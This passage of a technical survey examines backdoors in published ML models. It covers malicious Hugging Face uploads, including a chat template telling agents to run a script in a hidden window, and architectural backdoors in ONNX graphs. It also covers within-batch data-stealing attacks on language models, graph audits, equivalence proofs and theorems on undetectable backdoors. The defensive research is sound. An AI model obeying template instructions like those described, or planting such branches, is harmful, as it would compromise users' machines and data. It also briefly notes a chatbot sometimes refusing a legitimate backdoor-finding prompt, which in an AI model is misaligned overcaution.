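Researchers upload harmful-looking models to public hubs for reasons such as testing the hub's scanners or claiming a reward for finding a flaw. Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with their altered templates. Some uploads are clearly labeled. For example, the repository *GGUF Parser Security PoC* contains files that exploit arithmetic errors in programs that read GGUF, with a note that they are for security research only. It still had 112 downloads in a month, so a download count is a poor measure of how many people were deceived.

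The purpose is harder to establish when a model has no label. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* discusses goober2, a model whose pickle code tried to open a connection through which an outsider could control the user's computer. The connection led to a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made the model. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports two models that opened the same kind of connection. Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs, who found them, thought they looked like a test of a new technique, partly because they did not imitate any popular model. JFrog's researchers used harm to distinguish research from attacks, because a researcher's payload usually shows that an attack is possible without damaging anything, whereas these connections would have exposed a real user's machine.

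By that standard the Mir2k uploads were hostile. They contained a working password-stealing program, and the account hid it, reserved the names of expected models and waited several days before adding the instruction. The case against timdedid is a little weaker because the script is missing. But the template contained an instruction for agents to run the script in a hidden window, and ThreatRoundup describes the website that hosted the script as compromised. A researcher running a test would have had little reason to hide the window or use a compromised website.

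### No documented attack on a graph

There is no comparable case for graph-level backdoors. Two security companies include them in their public threat lists, which could give the impression that the companies have found some.

Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* explains what it means when the company's scanner reports an architectural backdoor in an ONNX file. It gives the example of a bank whose cheque-reading model enters the wrong amount, and refers readers to the 2022 paper by Bober-Irizar and colleagues. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* gives the examples of a red pixel in an image and a car that misreads road signs.

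All of these examples are hypothetical. Neither company names an affected model, an uploader or a date, or says how often its scanner has reported this problem. The entries therefore document a category of detection, but they are not evidence of an attack and include no proof of concept of their own.

Researchers made the known altered graphs themselves, including the rebuilt phone apps in *DeepPayload* and HiddenLayer's ShadowLogic models. No public report appears to identify a maliciously altered graph in a published model. This absence is weaker evidence that tampering is rare than the small number of template findings, because nobody seems to have published a survey of graphs as large as the template surveys. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer for certain inputs also does not need the hidden program or web address that exposed the November campaigns, and a victim might mistake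 the wrong answer for an ordinary model error.

### Ordinary malware in model repositories

Attackers more often use model hubs just to distribute malware. In late November 2026, JFrog's researchers found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host model demonstrations) and at least 201 model repositories from a single campaign. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the pages led visitors through GitHub to an outside site, where they received a password stealer instead of the game cheats they wanted. Some of the model repositories were empty. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them.

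An incident in May 2026 came closer to the use of a real model. The month before, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. Another account then published a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" with an almost identical description. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository also contained a Python script that downloaded and ran malware on Windows computers. The instructions for setting up the model were to run this script.

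The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer said these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Hugging Face removed it, and HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script. Several had "GGUF" in their names, but the attack did not depend on anything in a GGUF file.

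The Hacker News (2026) reports that the script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site. The attackers could therefore switch malware without changing any file in the repository or its hash. Checking the weights, the graph or the chat template would not have exposed the attack, because the malicious code was in the setup script.

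## What does an audit of the computational graph reveal?

In a graph audit, the auditor reads the stored operations without running them and tries to account for each one. This can expose an added branch even if nobody knows what triggers it. Nabeel and Starov argue that the scanners on model hubs do not analyze what a graph's operations do together.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of an ONNX file has five steps. Other formats that store a graph need much the same ones.

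1. Parse the file with a program that reads its structure without running the model.
2. List every input, output, operator and constant, including those in nested subgraphs.
3. Compare the list with the architecture that the publisher declares.
4. Trace every path from each input to each output.
5. Explain each departure from the declared architecture, or record it as unexplained.

Some common tools for inspecting models leave operations out. Langford and colleagues hid a set of logic gates in a small PyTorch model, and PyTorch's own summary of the model's layers did not list them. Torchviz, a program that draws PyTorch graphs, shows only components with trainable parameters, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors. Netron, a viewer for ONNX and other formats, shows the stored operations. Palo Alto Networks recommends it to users whose model fails the company's scan.

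In ONNX, an operation inside a nested subgraph can use a value from the surrounding graph even though the node that contains the subgraph does not list that value as an input. An auditor who follows only the listed inputs will miss the connection.

Tracing paths one at a time soon becomes impractical. Many image classifiers consist of blocks that each have a skip connection, an ordinary shortcut that carries values around the block's layers. Each block doubles the number of paths, so 16 blocks give 2^16, or 65,536, paths.

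Langford and colleagues suggest narrowing the search to values that the attacker can interpret, because a trigger detector has to read one of them. An attacker who does not know the weights can interpret only the raw input, the final output and the results of layers that training leaves fixed, so the defender needs to trace only those. But this holds only if the victim trains the model after the tampering. Someone who edits a finished model already has its weights and can work out what the values between any two layers mean. An auditor of a downloaded file can therefore start with the input and output but must also check the values between layers.

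### Signs of an added branch

According to Childress and colleagues, architectural backdoors typically appear as extra gating layers, direct routes from input to output, or custom operations that the source code does not contain. The table lists six signs worth checking, all of which also occur in ordinary models.

| Sign | How an attacker could use it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Control-flow node, such as a condition or loop | To run a different calculation for certain inputs | A text generator that handles its first token differently from later ones |
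| Comparison with a constant | To test for the trigger | An object detector that discards results with low scores |
| Custom operator | To keep a calculation out of the file, in separate code | Image decoding, or a faster version of a layer for one type of chip |
| Path that bypasses the main network | To let the input control the answer directly | The original size of a photograph, needed to position boxes on it |
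| Output selected between two sources | To replace the network's answer | A rule that blanks out results for padding |
| Unexplained constant the size of the output | To store a false answer | An adjustment that the last layer adds to its scores |

An attacker can avoid any one of these signs. The mask-based selector in *DeepPayload* needs no control-flow node, and it tests its threshold with subtraction instead of a comparison operator. Langford and colleagues searched for ways to build one type of logic gate from four basic operations. They found 1,067 that work exactly and 7,709 that work with a small error, so a list of forbidden combinations would never be complete.

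Langford and colleagues suggest a broader rule that forbids any chain of several operations without trainable weights unless the defender has approved it. Some harmless models break this rule, such as those that use Mish, a standard activation function made of such a chain. They also print part of the graph of an unaltered YOLOv5 model and remark that it looks a lot like a backdoor.

Constants are also hard to explain. The code for MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, contains a long table of fixed numbers, and automated design methods make such numbers common. Even an honest publisher may be unable to justify each one. Several connected signs, such as a threshold whose result decides between the network's answer and a stored constant, are much better evidence of tampering than any one of them alone.

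### An audit of the cat and dog classifier

Suppose the auditor has a copy of the cat and dog classifier altered with the DeepPayload method and knows the publisher's declared architecture.

| What the auditor lists | Clean graph | Altered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | One photograph, two probabilities | The same, under the same names |
| Resizing operations | None | One, to 160 by 160 pixels |
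| Separate networks | One | Two, both reading the photograph |
| Constants with two values | The last layer's adjustment | The last layer's adjustment and (0.01, 0.99) |
| Operations after the probabilities | None | Multiplication by a mask, then addition |

The first row reveals nothing, and file size reveals little, because the detector adds less than 1 per cent to the weights of even a small host such as MobileNetV2. The declared architecture explains none of the other rows.

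Dominance, a concept from compiler design, makes the path check exact. A node *dominates* the output if every path from the input to the output passes through it. Let x be the photograph, N the network's earlier layers, C its final classification layer, D the trigger detector, S the selector and y the answer. To test whether C dominates y, the auditor deletes C and checks whether any path still connects x to y. This test illustrates the idea and is not a published detector.

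| Graph | Paths from x to y | Does C dominate y? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | x → N → C → y | Yes |
| Selector after the final layer | x → N → C → S → y and x → D → S → y | No |
| Selector before the final layer | x → N → S → C → y and x → D → S → C → y | Yes |
| Detector that reads only the answer | x → N → C → S → y and x → N → C → D → S → y | Yes |

The test detects the DeepPayload design in the second row because deleting C leaves the route through the detector intact. It misses the design in the third row, where the branch rejoins the network before C. The selector in that design chooses between the network's internal values and a stored set of values that C will classify as "dog", so every path includes C but the trigger still controls the answer. The checkerboard branch that Bober-Irizar and colleagues built also rejoins before the final layers.

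In the fourth row, the detector checks the model's output instead of the photograph. HiddenLayer's change from "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian" works this way. Palo Alto Networks describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. A scanner that searched only for such a path would miss this design.

The auditor can strengthen the test by listing every node that dominates the output and comparing the list with the one for the declared architecture. In a simple chain, every layer dominates the output. The early return in the third row bypasses N, so the layers in N disappear from the list. In a network with skip connections, the layers inside a block never dominate the output, but the points where paths rejoin do. A branch that begins and ends inside one block doesn't remove those points from the list, and neither does a detector that reads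 only the answer. Both still add operations, so the inventory can reveal them when the path test does not.

### Comparing the graph with a reference

An architecture's name is an imprecise standard for comparison. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 code in PyTorch's model library differs from both the original design and a popular community version. A graph from a reference model is much more precise, but two harmless copies of a graph can still look different, so the auditor has to normalise both before comparing them.

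The comparison should match nodes by their operator, their settings and the source of each input, and ignore node names, which export programs often generate automatically. This method also works when the files list nodes in different orders, since two operations that do not depend on each other can appear in either order.

Operator fusion is harder to handle. To make a model faster, an optimiser may combine several operations into one. Suppose one layer computes 2x + 1, and the next multiplies the result by 3 and adds 4:

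3(2x + 1) + 4 = 6x + 7

The fused graph has one layer instead of two and contains the numbers 6 and 7, neither of which appears in the original. Apart from rounding, the two graphs give the same answer for every x. The auditor therefore needs to run both graphs through the same version of the same optimiser, with the same settings, before comparing them.

Quantisation also changes the graph, because it can add operations that convert numbers between levels of precision. Many variants exist. To evaluate the Batch Isolation Checker, which checks whether one user's data can affect another's results, *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* collected 1,680 distinct files from 519 ONNX repositories, counting only two levels of precision. An auditor with a full-precision reference can quantise it with the tool used for the suspect file and compare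 the two files.

After normalisation, any operation, connection or constant without a match needs an explanation. The comparison would reveal an extra branch wherever it rejoined the network, so the auditor does not have to recognise a backdoor or guess its trigger. But the normalisation rules must not remove too much. If they ignored small constants, for example, the comparison would miss a change to a detection threshold.

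Langford and colleagues advise checking the graph after the compiler has optimised it, since a compromised compiler can add a branch that the distributed file does not contain. Optimisation also makes the graph harder to read, so an auditor can first compare the distributed file with the publisher's, then compare the compiled graph with one that a trusted compiler produced from the same file.

Users have to set up these comparisons themselves. Schulz and colleagues note that ONNX Runtime's documentation describes no built-in integrity check or graph signing.

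### An early version for training code

Before *DeepPayload*, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) proposed exact graph comparison as a defence against malicious training code. In the attack it studies, an attacker alters the code that calculates the loss, a number that measures the model's errors and guides training. During training, the altered code creates examples with a trigger and adds their loss to the ordinary loss. The backdoor ends up in the weights, but creating it takes at least one extra pass through the model, which adds operations to the training graph.

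In the proposed defense, an expert first builds and checks the correct graph, then signs it and publishes it with the code. At every training step, a program compares the current graph with the signed one and requires an exact match. It must check every step because the attack can succeed even if the extra loss is present in only some of them. It must compare the graphs rather than just count the loss calculations because malicious code can calculate a loss without calling the usual functions.

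The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code, not the trusted graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that it would fail if the code could update the model without changing the computational graph, though they knew of no efficient way to do this. They built a prototype with Graphviz, a program for drawing graphs, and illustrated the difference on ResNet18, but reported no detection or false-alarm rate. Exact matching suits training because the same code builds the graph at each step, but a distributed model may have passed through several converters, so comparing files also requires normalisation.

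### How strong is static inspection?

Childress and colleagues judge that static inspection is quick and finds obvious added structures, but often misses logic that is disguised or closely interwoven with the network. They recommend keeping a record of the intended architecture for comparison and also testing important models with unusual inputs.

This judgement is reasonable for an audit without a reference but less convincing for an exact comparison against one. Childress and colleagues write that graph comparison frequently fails when an attacker spreads the trigger logic over several layers, because each fragment relies on normal activations (the values that pass through the network). They support this with a source they cite elsewhere for activation clustering, a method that looks for unusual activations. But a comparison of stored operations does not use activations, so spreading out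 the extra operations does not hide them. A missing or compromised reference is a more serious weakness.

### Can people recognise the added code?

The most frequently quoted figure on human detection comes from a study by Langford and colleagues of 11 people from a university computer science department (five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral candidates). In the first part, participants compared pairs of models without being warned about backdoors. When only one model in a pair had a backdoor, they preferred it in 12 of 36 choices, or 33 per cent. They mostly gave coding style, the model's simplicity and whether they already knew the model as reasons for their choices.

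The researchers then warned the participants about backdoors, gave them two minutes per model, and asked them to point out anything suspicious. Six of the models had a backdoor.

| Model with a backdoor | Times examined | Backdoor identified |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 |

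The rows add up to 11 correct identifications in 30 attempts, which gives the published rate of 37 per cent. The preprint prints a total of 10, apparently by mistake. Two models account for eight of the 11, so a different selection of backdoors could easily have produced a very different rate. Participants were unsure about half of their correct answers. In 10 of 25 attempts on clean models, they suspected something harmless, most often ordinary code that downloads trained weights from a link.

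Childress and colleagues misreport the result as showing that only 37 per cent of "professional reviewers" noticed an added subgraph. Most of the participants were students, and the percentage refers to attempts, not people. Langford and colleagues describe their own results as anecdotal.

The participants also read Python source code rather than a graph. The SwinTransformer backdoor's code used letters from other alphabets that look like "x", so that several variables appeared to be one. Only one person in six found it, even though the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters. In an exported graph, the lookalike names would not matter, because the connections would show which values each operation uses. The GoogLeNet backdoor might be hard to find in either form, because it reads and changes only the model's output and so needs no path around the network.

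In July 2026, Briglia and colleagues reported a similar study with 14 participants, including three from industry. Each received a clean and an altered version of the code for Qwen3-VL and BLIP, two models that handle images and text. Participants had no warning during the first 15 minutes, and nobody raised a security concern. Eight preferred the altered code for Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the altered code for BLIP. The researchers then described the type of backdoor and allowed five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

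The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because participants received only the relevant files instead of having to search a whole repository. The added code made up 1 to 1.5 per cent of each file. A diff tool would have listed those lines immediately, though it could not have shown which version was genuine. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on a quick reading, and it supports using such a tool to compare files with a trusted copy.

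### Language models as auditors

In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave two chatbots the same six altered models. They tried three prompts: a general question about whether anything looked suspicious, a direct request to find a backdoor, and a definition of architectural backdoors with an example.

Google's Bard explicitly identified about half of the backdoors with each of the first two prompts. It identified only two with the third prompt, which it sometimes refused to answer. GPT-3.5 found almost none. It flagged the lookalike letters once, as a possible typo.

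Bard did somewhat better than the participants, but it also raised false suspicions. When the researchers asked the general question about two clean models, it mentioned five harmless components in one and four in the other. Both chatbots are now obsolete, so these results are weak evidence of what a 2026 language model could do. Six examples are also too few to establish an error rate.

### No published error rates for graph audits

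Searches found no tool from 2025 or 2026 with measured detection and false-alarm rates for added branches in ONNX or TensorFlow graphs. The public threat lists of Palo Alto Networks and JFrog don't include these rates either.

Childress and colleagues' survey describes results from Guardian, a scanner by the security company Protect AI. In six months, Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. These totals appear to cover every type of problem, with no separate figure for graphs. Guardian flagged one file, SoccerTwos.onnx, for an architectural backdoor. The name suggests a model that plays a football game, which might have a harmless bypass, such as a list of forbidden moves that goes straight to the output stage.

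The survey describes these findings inconsistently. In one place it calls them the first confirmed backdoors added during export, and in another it treats them as only suspicious because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches. The second description fits the evidence better. Without a known trigger or a comparison with the original, nobody can tell how many of the warnings are correct.

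There is also no suitable test collection. Childress and colleagues note that most public benchmarks contain backdoors from poisoned training data, while examples of altered graphs exist only in small separate collections. A useful benchmark would need many clean graphs from different exporters, including unusual graphs such as YOLOv5's, and altered graphs with several kinds of branch.

*DeBackdoor* (2025) reports detection rates for several methods that test the behaviour of image classifiers. On one standard set of images, an older method called ABS found 37 per cent of models whose trigger was a small patch and 61 per cent of those whose trigger was a blended pattern, with false-alarm rates of 4 and 5 per cent. These figures measure how well a method finds triggers by experiment, so they do not show how accurate a graph audit is.

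Briglia and colleagues also tested a detector for their own backdoor, which shifts the values between two layers. The detector runs alongside the model and calculates how similar each layer's values are to those of the previous layer. It learns the usual pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs that depart from it.

| Model | Triggered inputs detected | False alarms on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
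| BLIP | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
| Qwen3-VL | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

At these rates, 10,000 ordinary requests would produce about 990 false alarms with BLIP and 260 with Qwen3-VL. The detector can also help an auditor find the trigger, because the word that contributed most to each alarm was the trigger in 94.0 per cent of cases for BLIP and 99.8 per cent for Qwen3-VL.

The tests covered only backdoors that change the values at a single layer. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading smaller changes over several layers. The detector also responds only when someone uses the trigger, so it cannot show that a file is safe before deployment.

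## What can be proved about a graph, and what cannot?

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including inputs with a trigger that nobody knows. Audits and tests can miss a backdoor if nobody notices the odd operation or tries the right input. But a proof needs an exact statement, and "this graph contains no backdoor" is too vague. The statements "no user's data can affect another user's output" and "these two graphs always compute the same function" are exact enough, and researchers have built tools that can prove each of them for real models.

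### How one user's data can reach another

A server usually runs a model on several people's requests at once, which is known as batching and makes better use of expensive chips. It stacks the requests as rows of one tensor, runs the graph once and returns each row of the result to the person who sent that request. Batching is safe only if the graph keeps the rows separate, but ONNX includes operations that can copy values from one row to another.

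In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler and three colleagues show how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker edits the graph before the server loads it, then sends requests like any other user. The added operations check the start of the attacker's prompt for a trigger and, if it is present, carry out one of three attacks on another user in the same batch.

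| Attack | What the added operations do | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Get | Copy the victim's output into the attacker's row | The reply meant for the victim |
| Set | Copy the attacker's output into the victim's row | Control of what the victim reads |
| Steer | Shift the model's internal values in a chosen direction | A biased reply, a refusal, or a reply that repeats the prompt |

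The get attack delivers the victim's reply but not the question, because the model has already processed the question when the added operations act. Steering recovers the question by making the model repeat it in its reply. The get and set attacks together need only 19 extra operations in Gemma-2B, a language model whose graph has more than 4,000. They add about 8 KB to a 5.7 GB model.

Küchler and colleagues ran no experiments on the get and set attacks, because copying a row works every time the trigger fires. But their printed example assumes that the attacker is first in the batch and the victim second, and real attackers do not control who shares their batch. The researchers accept that this complicates attacks on a chosen person, and consider untargeted eavesdropping the more realistic threat.

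They did test steering, on three language models with 100 random texts each. With the best layer and wording, the models repeated the prompt in 93, 100 and 99 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for the unaltered models. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, and one layer gave only 7 per cent for Gemma, no better than the unaltered model. But an attacker can try every layer in advance and keep the best.

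### Tracing who owns each number

The same team built the Batch Isolation Checker, which analyses an ONNX graph before deployment. It gives each user's input a numbered ownership label. For every tensor in the graph, it keeps a *shadow tensor* of the same shape that holds labels instead of data. Each type of operator has a rule for deriving its output labels from its input labels. The graph passes only if no row of the final output carries another user's label.

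A large batch has a huge number of possible combinations of users, so the checker stores only the lowest and highest label that could have influenced each number. If these are equal, the number depends on one user. If they differ, it depends on at least two. To combine two numbers with label pairs (p, q) and (r, s), the checker calculates

(p, q) ⋆ (r, s) = (min(p, r), max(q, s))

The model's weights belong to nobody, so they carry the neutral pair (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other pair unchanged.

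Suppose user 1 sends the numbers 1 and 3, and user 2 sends 2 and 5. The graph has three operators, which double every number, find the largest number in the whole batch, and divide every number by that maximum.

| Step | User 1's data | User 1's labels | User 2's data | User 2's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 and 3 | (1, 1) | 2 and 5 | (2, 2) |
| Double | 2 and 6 | (1, 1) | 4 and 10 | (2, 2) |
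| Find the batch maximum | 10, shared | (1, 2) | 10, shared | (1, 2) |
| Divide by the maximum | 0.2 and 0.6 | (1, 2) | 0.4 and 1 | (1, 2) |

The graph fails because user 1's row should carry only label 1. The leak is real, since changing user 2's input from 5 to 10 raises the maximum to 20 and changes user 1's result to 0.1 and 0.3. If the second operator computed a separate maximum for each row, the labels would stay separate and the graph would pass.

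The checker works without being given a trigger or activating one. In the get attack, whether the added operations copy the victim's row depends on the prompt. The analysis has to account for every possible prompt, so the victim's label appears in the attacker's row even if no test includes the trigger.

This caution also causes false alarms. Suppose a graph adds user 2's number to user 1's and then subtracts it. The result depends only on user 1, but it keeps both labels because the formula above never removes a label. Passing the check therefore proves isolation, but a graph that fails may still keep users isolated, so a failure is only a reason to investigate.

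### What the checker found in 1,680 files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files collected from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 (21.5 per cent) keep users' data separate and found leaks in 269 (16 per cent). The other 1,050 received neither verdict. A file could go without a verdict if it failed ONNX's own correctness check, if the size of a tensor depended on the data, if the model did not use batching, or if the checker had no rule for one of its operators. The researchers write that the checker covers many operators but give no number, and they say full coverage is difficult because the field keeps adding new ones.

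All 269 leaks were accidental and came from an operator called DynamicQuantizeLinear. It saves memory by rounding a tensor's values to 256 evenly spaced levels between the lowest and highest values in the whole batch. If user 1's values run from 0 to 2.55 and set the range, the levels are 0.01 apart and 1.234 becomes 1.23. Adding another user's row that contains 25.5 widens the spacing to 0.1, and user 1's number becomes 1.2. The researchers consider such a leak difficult to exploit. Earlier studies had found similar accidental leaks in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.

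Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a rented server with 32 virtual processors, and a model needs checking only once per configuration. The team did not report a detection rate for its own attacks, arguing that the checker catches them by construction. This holds as long as the rule for every operator is correct. The proof also relies on other software. ONNX lists "limited formal verification" of its file checker and of the code that infers tensor sizes among its known limitations.

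Each proof covers one fixed set of input sizes. An attacker could add a branch that leaks data only when prompts have a certain length, so an operator has to check every size that the server will use. The proof also assumes that the server forms batches correctly and that the compiler adds nothing. It does not cover side channels such as timing, where one user learns something about another from how long a reply takes.

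A much larger gap is that the check can miss backdoors that stay within one row. The selector in *DeepPayload* replaces a user's answer when that user's photograph contains the trigger. No data crosses between users, so a graph with this selector can pass the check. Ruling out such a backdoor requires a proof about the function that the whole graph computes.

### Proving that two graphs compute the same function

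Equivalence checking starts from two graphs, one of them trusted, and a list of rewrite rules. Each rule pairs two arrangements of operations that always give the same result. The tool puts both graphs into a shared structure called an e-graph and groups the nodes it has shown to be equal. Applying a rule can merge two groups, which may allow more merges further along the graph. If the two output nodes end up in the same group, the graphs compute the same function.

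For example, one graph multiplies the lists (2, 3) and (4, 5) element by element and adds the products, which gives 8 + 15 = 23. Another graph splits the work between two chips. One computes 8, the other computes 15, and a final operation adds the results. By rule, splitting the lists and adding the partial results never changes the total. Applying this rule merges the outputs of the two graphs, and the proof holds for any numbers. If the second graph lacked the final addition, no correct rule could merge them.

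Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, apply this method to language models that run across many chips. Their tool, Scalify, compares the distributed graph with a simpler graph for a single device. On an ordinary six-core processor with 16 GB of memory, it verified the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in 48 seconds and the 405-billion-parameter version in 2 minutes 37 seconds.

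Scalify achieves these times by cutting each graph at the boundaries between layers and reusing a layer's result for later layers with the same structure. Without the cuts, it ran out of resources even on the 8-billion-parameter model. Its running time does not depend on the size of the tensors, because it analyzes the operations without running them on actual numbers.

In tests, Scalify detected 17 of 19 known programming errors and found five new ones in Amazon's software. It missed the other two because they arose outside the stage at which the compiler builds the graph. All of these errors were accidental, so the tests don't show how often it would detect tampering. But the same logic applies to tampering. A graph with an added selector gives a different answer for at least one input, so no chain of correct rules can prove it equal to the original.

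Zulkifli and colleagues describe Scalify as sound but not complete. If its rules are correct, any equality it proves is true, but it can fail to prove that two equal graphs are equal, for instance if it has no rule for a harmless optimisation. A failed proof therefore does not show tampering. The team wrote the rules by hand, as 25 general templates. *TensorRight* (2025) describes a way to check such rules automatically for tensors of any size and any number of dimensions.

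The proof also needs a trustworthy baseline. Scalify's two graphs come from the same compiler, so a compromised compiler could add the same branch to both. Childress and colleagues consider formal verification promising but name two obstacles: the size of modern models, and compiled graphs that differ from their source. Scalify's running times weaken the objection about size, at least for this kind of comparison.

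### Rounding and operators that nobody can see into

The rewrite rules treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In exact arithmetic, the order of an addition makes no difference. In the 64-bit arithmetic that most computers use,

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

because the 1 is too small to survive next to such a large number. Two graphs that Scalify has proved equal can therefore still return slightly different values, and large rounding errors remain possible. An equivalence proof shows that the graphs describe the same mathematics, which is weaker than a guarantee of identical outputs.

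It is also hard to prove anything about some operators because the graph does not show how they work. Fast inference engines replace many small operations with one fused block of machine-specific code, and the graph contains only the block's name. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes EMERGE, a tool meant to handle such blocks. It compares a model's implementation in Hugging Face's Transformers library with the one in vLLM.

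EMERGE runs both versions and looks for intermediate values that match within a small tolerance (0.01 by default). Each match suggests a possible rewrite rule. If the operators in the rule have a precise definition, a program called a solver tries to prove the rule. Otherwise, EMERGE tests the rule on random inputs. Across five model families, it established equivalence in 11 to 350 seconds for models of up to 12 billion parameters. Of the 86 rules it used, the solver proved 64, and the other 22 only passed tests.

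Those 22 rules are a serious weakness when checking for a backdoor, because random inputs are very unlikely to contain a trigger. EMERGE also examines only the branches that its inputs activate, so it missed two of 13 known bugs, although nobody had tried to hide them. A buyer of such a tool should ask which parts of the result were proved and which were tested.

### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can detect

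Equivalence checking depends on a trusted graph. For cases without one, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no general program can take any model and report whether it has a backdoor.

Their definition compares two ways of producing a classifier. An honest training procedure returns a model h. A malicious procedure returns a model h̃ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input and alter it slightly so that h̃ changes its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

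|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]| is negligible

D outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored. "Efficient" means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than any such power grows. The test therefore flags clean and backdoored models almost equally often, so its result is useless for telling them apart.

The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the examiner can only send inputs and read the answers. In the white-box version, the examiner also sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

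| Result | Models covered | Examiner's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Black-box | Digital signatures are secure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks built on random Fourier features | White-box | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard |
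| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network, obfuscated after training | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The black-box construction adds a step that checks whether inconspicuous digits of the input contain a valid digital signature. Without the secret signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input for which the altered model and the original disagree. This is the strongest argument against relying on output tests to find an added branch. But the proof does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the graph.

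The white-box constructions for random networks do not change the graph. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set some of the weights. Detecting the change would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The problem is either Continuous Learning With Errors, which involves finding a faint repeating pattern in random-looking data, or Sparse PCA, which involves finding a few coordinates along which noisy data vary slightly more than expected.

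These proofs apply to a narrow class of models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), they need a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, but the weights of a trained network follow no known formula. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that the construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors gives its owner little advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as strong.

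### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to neural networks trained by any method. It assumes that even honest companies obfuscate a model before releasing it, to protect trade secrets or private training data. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing its answers. Indistinguishability obfuscation, a precise form of this, ensures that if two programs of equal size give the same answer for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

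If that assumption holds and one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a company can plant a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect, even with the full released model. Someone who sees examples of triggered inputs can't use them to create new ones. A version for language models also needs a method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use, and note that the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits. An ordinary ONNX file has a readable graph, so the 2024 theorem does not show that an attacker could hide a branch there. In practice, the theorem justifies less trust in an unreadable graph, even when the publisher has an honest reason for it.

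Bogdanov and colleagues' own result needs no obfuscation and covers networks with many layers. The backdoored and honest models come from almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an examiner tell them apart. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor key lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which could help someone evade a detection system but is different from being able to choose the output.

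### What the theorems leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true of a universal, efficient detector, because it would have to succeed on the models in their proofs. Some backdoors may still be detectable. A tool could find every added branch in ordinary ONNX graphs but fail on tampered random weights, without contradicting these results.

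The theorems also don't rule out proving a narrower property. The Batch Isolation Checker tracks only where data can travel, so it doesn't need to determine whether a model has a backdoor, and its conclusion holds either way.

The definition also doesn't rule out comparison with a trusted reference, because it covers an examiner who has only one model and must decide which procedure produced it. An examiner who also has the publisher's file can look for differences between the two. But if the publisher planted the backdoor, both copies contain it and the comparison won't reveal it.

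For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training itself. The company that trains the model would supply a proof that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the customer provided or that several independent servers generated together. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The method also suits only customers who already know exactly how to train the model and are buying computing power, because a customer who is paying for expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

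## Can comparing a deployed model with its source reveal an added step?

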